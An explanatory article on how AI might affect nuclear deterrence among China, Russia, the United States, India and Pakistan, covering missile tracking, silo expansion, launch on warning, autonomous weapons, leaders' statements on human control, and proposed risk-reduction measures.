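Chinese military and civilian researchers worry that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. This is the main finding of a New York Times review of more than 100 of their recent studies, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review, published on November 23, 2026, is the fullest public account of Chinese thinking.

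Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* describes this as a hypothetical scenario.

The figure makes more sense for an attack that the United States starts than for a response to a warning. On Blair's schedule for a Russian attack, a president who decided that fast would have only satellite data. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears a US strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move.

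Even a 90-second decision wouldn't be enough to catch a launcher that had dropped out of sight, because a long-range missile needs about 31 minutes to arrive. After 15 to 30 minutes of deliberation and the missile's flight, a launcher moving at up to 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 2,950 to 5,200 square kilometers. With a 90-second decision, the area is about 1,470 square kilometers, nearly the size of Greater London. The faster decision would help much more against launchers still in their garages.

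Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Times that, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defense to weaken China's retaliation. He said such risks carry considerable weight in China's strategic thinking.

The Times review is good evidence of Chinese fear but not of an American capability. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and includes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers everywhere also have an incentive to stress a rival's progress, because doing so helps justify their own programs.

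Chinese experts don't all expect AI to be destabilizing. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua which argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. According to the report, a state could offset some of the danger by building stronger silos. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors check arms control agreements.

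The People's Liberation Army, China's military, also has doubts about relying on AI. Two of its institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and mislead nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China is being cautious, whereas Horowitz's thesis predicts that it would take risks.

### More silos, and perhaps a faster trigger

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads and the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed warheads and thousands more in storage.

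AI can't have been the original reason for China's nuclear expansion. According to UDN, President Xi Jinping began it about ten years ago to make sure that enough missiles would survive a first strike. China built one of its largest silo fields, near Hami, between 2020 and 2023. By then, accurate American warheads and missile defenses already gave China good reason to worry. AI may be a reason to continue the expansion, and the Times reported that AI could make China less willing to accept limits.

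Missile defense is probably the stronger motive, at least in public. In a May 2025 statement with Russia, China condemned Golden Dome as damaging to strategic stability, according to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025). Some US officials suspect a more ambitious goal, such as matching the American arsenal or abandoning China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) concludes that these worst cases are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

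China now has about 320 new silos in its northern deserts. Their locations are public, which makes them an odd response to a fear of better tracking, but attacking them would use up many American warheads. An attacker that didn't know which silos were empty would have to hit them all, and firing two warheads at each would take 640, more than a third of the US deployed force.

The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of its silos with missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* reports that researchers monitoring the sites with commercial satellite images haven't found enough evidence to confirm this, though the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted signals. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that China keeps most of its warheads in storage and had only about 34 on missiles in January 2026. If this estimate and the Pentagon's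 are both right, most of the missiles in the silos have no warhead and aren't ready for a nuclear strike.

That would have to change if China adopted launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike". The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that the Pentagon believes China is making progress toward this capability. As evidence that China could launch missiles from many silos quickly, the Pentagon disclosed that China had launched several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024. In a November 2025 white paper, China listed early warning and rapid response among the abilities it wants, but didn't say it planned to fire before enemy warheads landed.

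China is also developing the sensors and the chain of command it would need. Saalman cites a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which found that nuclear orders would most likely go from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the regional commands. This saves time but removes officers who might question an order. China is thought to be adding warning satellites and long-range radars, and technical and media reports cited by Saalman suggest that it uses AI in radars and early-warning platforms, among other systems.

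China therefore fits Horowitz's thesis only in part. Its confidence in its second strike seems low, but it has mostly acquired hardware, including submarine-launched missiles, one of which it test-fired in July 2026. Horowitz mentions in a footnote that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, the expansion that alarms Washington could also make China less likely to automate. Launch on warning is the exception, because it would make China's safety depend on fast, accurate sensor reports.

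### Russia's Perimeter and its uncrewed weapons

Analysts still disagree about how the Soviet Union's Perimeter system worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts Horowitz cites, the system would check for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate.

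None of this used machine learning, and in one way it reduced the pressure to launch quickly. A leader who trusts such a system doesn't have to fire on a doubtful warning, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is real and the leader dies. But the system also creates a new way for a war to start by mistake, if it falsely detects an attack while the links to Moscow are down. Using AI to recognize an attack could make that mistake more or less likely, and Russia would have no way to test which.

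Russia's newer weapons go further in removing human operators. Poseidon is a large, torpedo-like underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead. Horowitz reports that its existence is disputed. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of the nuclear-powered drone, according to Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi*. Radio Znad Wilii's *Trump ogłosił porozumienie z Chinami w sprawie metali ziem rzadkich* reports that Putin also announced a test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to start testing US nuclear weapons "on an equal basis".

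Russia's Poseidon drone wouldn't necessarily make a nuclear war faster. Even at 100 km/h, it would take almost three days to cross 7,000 kilometers of ocean. The danger is greater if Russia leaves it near an enemy coast for years, as Horowitz says it could in theory. With almost no radio contact, the onboard software might have to determine whether an order was genuine, or what to do after months without any message, decisions that a submarine's crew can make together.

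Russia is a difficult case for the thesis because its second strike looks secure, with about 1,800 deployed warheads in silos, on trucks and in submarines, yet it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than any other state. Horowitz argues that Russia relies on nuclear weapons earlier in a war because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. Russia may also doubt that its missiles will get through future US defenses, which an underwater drone avoids completely. Both explanations suggest that confidence depends on more than the number of weapons likely to survive.

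### The United States is cautious about launch and ambitious about everything else

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order, possibly to the assessments that reach the president. But the government hasn't said which assessments count as critical, or whether having an officer read an AI summary is enough to meet the promise.

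The policy may also be changing. When Saalman's survey came out in February 2026, the Trump administration had not published a nuclear review of its own, and its 2025 AI plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation.

The known and suspected uses of AI in US nuclear forces are mostly mundane. Saalman found signs of AI use in the maintenance and planning of B-52H bombers, the testing of communications equipment and the management of the warhead stockpile. The national laboratories that design and maintain the warheads use OpenAI's models. The evidence for some of these uses comes from unofficial reports, and none of them involves deciding whether to launch. Software that predicts when a bomber needs a new part doesn't affect decision time, though it might keep more bombers ready to fly.

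The United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. Saalman warns that this difference could complicate rules for systems with both roles, such as aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. A rival that sees such an aircraft take off can't tell which standard applies.

American caution about uncrewed nuclear weapons fits Horowitz's thesis. The US Air Force considered flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew but decided against an uncrewed nuclear version. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that a "man in the loop" mattered particularly for the nuclear mission.

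But the thesis also implies that American caution at home isn't enough. The United States is using AI to find targets and plan strikes faster. If that makes China or Russia less sure of its second strike, and the thesis is right, that country will take more risks with its own systems. Washington could then face a more dangerous opponent even though American nuclear command had hardly changed.

Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 paper that ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions, and Horowitz notes that China has taken the same position. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that AI will still shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch, and Shanahan makes much the same point.

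### India and Pakistan have minutes, not half an hour

A missile between neighbors arrives much sooner than one that crosses the Arctic. For a missile fired at the most efficient angle over a short distance R, the time it spends coasting is roughly

√(2R / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 690 kilometers apart, which gives a little over six minutes, plus about a minute while the engine burns. On Blair's schedule, the US president's briefing would still be going on when the warhead landed.

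AI can't do much about this. In the earlier example where AI saved three minutes before a decision, assessing the attack and briefing the president still took seven minutes. An Indian or Pakistani leader would have no time left to choose a response or carry it out. Launch on warning therefore isn't realistic against a strike on the capital. The alternatives are to rely on weapons that can survive an attack, or to let officers fire if they lose contact with their leaders. Horowitz worries that faster conventional wars could push states toward the second option.

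India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. There seems to be no public evidence that either used AI for nuclear warning or command during the fighting, or has introduced it since.

India publishes little about the subject. Saalman found that official Indian sources discuss AI mostly for conventional fighting, border surveillance and disaster relief, and that Indian officials are reluctant to talk about nuclear uses. India appears to use AI in manufacturing its nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. It is also developing uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones that could have nuclear roles later. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2025, India said that human judgment and oversight were essential.

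Horowitz suggests that Pakistan's vulnerability might tempt it to automate, but does not report that it has done so. The same short flight times also give Pakistan a reason for caution, because officers would have almost no time to find the error in a false alarm from an automated system before acting on it.

### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House published these words and that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. According to the Times review, the two governments have held no official follow-up talks.

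China has since used vaguer language. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" and didn't single out nuclear ones, as Saalman points out. This returned to wording from 2021. The change might mean that China wants a broader rule, or that it wants more freedom.

Some important states have not joined wider agreements on military AI. About 60 countries have endorsed a US-sponsored declaration on responsible military use of AI, and 63 endorsed a plan from a 2024 summit on the same subject, but China and India have endorsed neither.

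Traditional arms control is faring worse. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* (2026) reports that President Trump refused to extend New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces. US officials want any replacement to include China, but China says its arsenal is too small for it to take part. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed.

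New START did not regulate software, but it did limit deployed warheads. Without that limit, a state that fears a disarming first strike has to plan for a larger attack as well as a faster one.

### What was agreed at Shenzhen?

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met together for the first time on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen. Reports differ on what they agreed about AI, largely because Xi and Trump also met separately that day.

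In a joint declaration of four short points, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI. According to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026), all three governments published nearly identical versions, which differed mainly in the order of the leaders' names.

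Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but that pledge isn't in the declaration. It may come from the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump, in which the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control.

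The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more specific. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that this agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

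| Statement | Published text | What people should control | Does it link AI to nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes, from both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Yes, from China | "Relevant weapon systems" | Not explicitly |
| Three-way declaration, November 2026 | Yes, from all three governments | Nothing on AI | No |
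| Xi to Trump, November 2026 | Yes, from China | AI in general | No |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | No | Major military operations | Not explicitly |

If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers more than the 2024 one, since it would apply to a conventional attack on missile bases. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves 1,000 targets an hour is involved in every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

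The nuclear dialogue has no date or agenda. Putin said afterward that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could still be useful as a place to raise AI. According to UDN, the three-way summit didn't discuss AI in connection with nuclear weapons.

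In May 2026, Beijing confirmed plans for a separate formal dialogue with the United States on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes it as a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats. Neither report mentions nuclear command.

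### Which proposals would slow things down?

A promise of human control is almost impossible to verify. From outside, a launch order that a president considered for ten minutes looks the same as one that software recommended and the president approved in ten seconds. Inspectors would have to examine a state's most secret computers, and the state could change the software the day after they left. Such promises may still influence how a military designs its systems, but a rival can't rely on them for its safety.

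Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy, so an accident between two drones would be less likely to start a fight. The United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents between their ships.

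Such an agreement could also set minimum distances, which would give operators more time to react. Two drones flying toward each other at 200 km/h each would close a 2-kilometer gap in 18 seconds. If they had to stay 20 kilometers apart, operators would have three minutes to turn them around. Each side could check compliance with its own radars, without seeing the other's software. The rule would not limit the search for mobile launchers, though, and a state might break it in a crisis to see how the other side reacted.

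States could also promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. A leader who expects to stay in contact with the missile force can wait longer, so the promise would remove a reason to hurry, though it wouldn't slow any machine. A bombed command bunker would be obvious, and telescopes and radars could detect a satellite that came too close to an early-warning satellite. A ban on cyberattacks would be harder to verify, because a state can hide them and the same break-in can serve for spying or sabotage. Horowitz adds that some command systems handle both conventional and nuclear forces, and a state at war would be reluctant to leave those alone.

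Brookings proposes a more modest US-China dialogue on specific AI risks. The two sides would meet regularly, compare how they identify and reduce each risk, and perhaps contact each other between meetings about urgent events. They wouldn't negotiate limits, so the dialogue wouldn't require verification. Saalman suggests focusing on what AI does in particular weapons and sensors, because China, India and the United States reveal more about that than about their nuclear policies. For example, officials could compare how they test software that recognizes missile launches.

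| Measure | Effect on speed | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Keeps a person at the last step, but sets no minimum time | No |
| Minimum distances between drones | Gives operators more time to step in | Yes, with radar |
| No attacks on nuclear command systems | Gives leaders less reason to hurry | Physical attacks yes, cyberattacks mostly no |
| Regular talks on AI risks | None directly, but could prevent misunderstandings | Nothing to check |
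| Storing warheads away from missiles | Adds hours before a launch | Partly, with inspections |

Storing warheads apart from their missiles, the last measure in the table, would slow a nuclear launch the most, and China already seems to do this with most of its warheads. Inspectors could check a sample of silos without learning anything about a state's software. But a missile without a warhead can't be fired on warning, and an attacker might be able to destroy many warheads at a few storage sites. China would have to give up the quick response that the Pentagon thinks China is trying to build, just as Chinese researchers are warning that American attacks could become faster. The United States would have to exempt its submarines, which have nowhere else to store their warheads, and China would probably see submarines as the weapons most likely to strike its silos with little warning.
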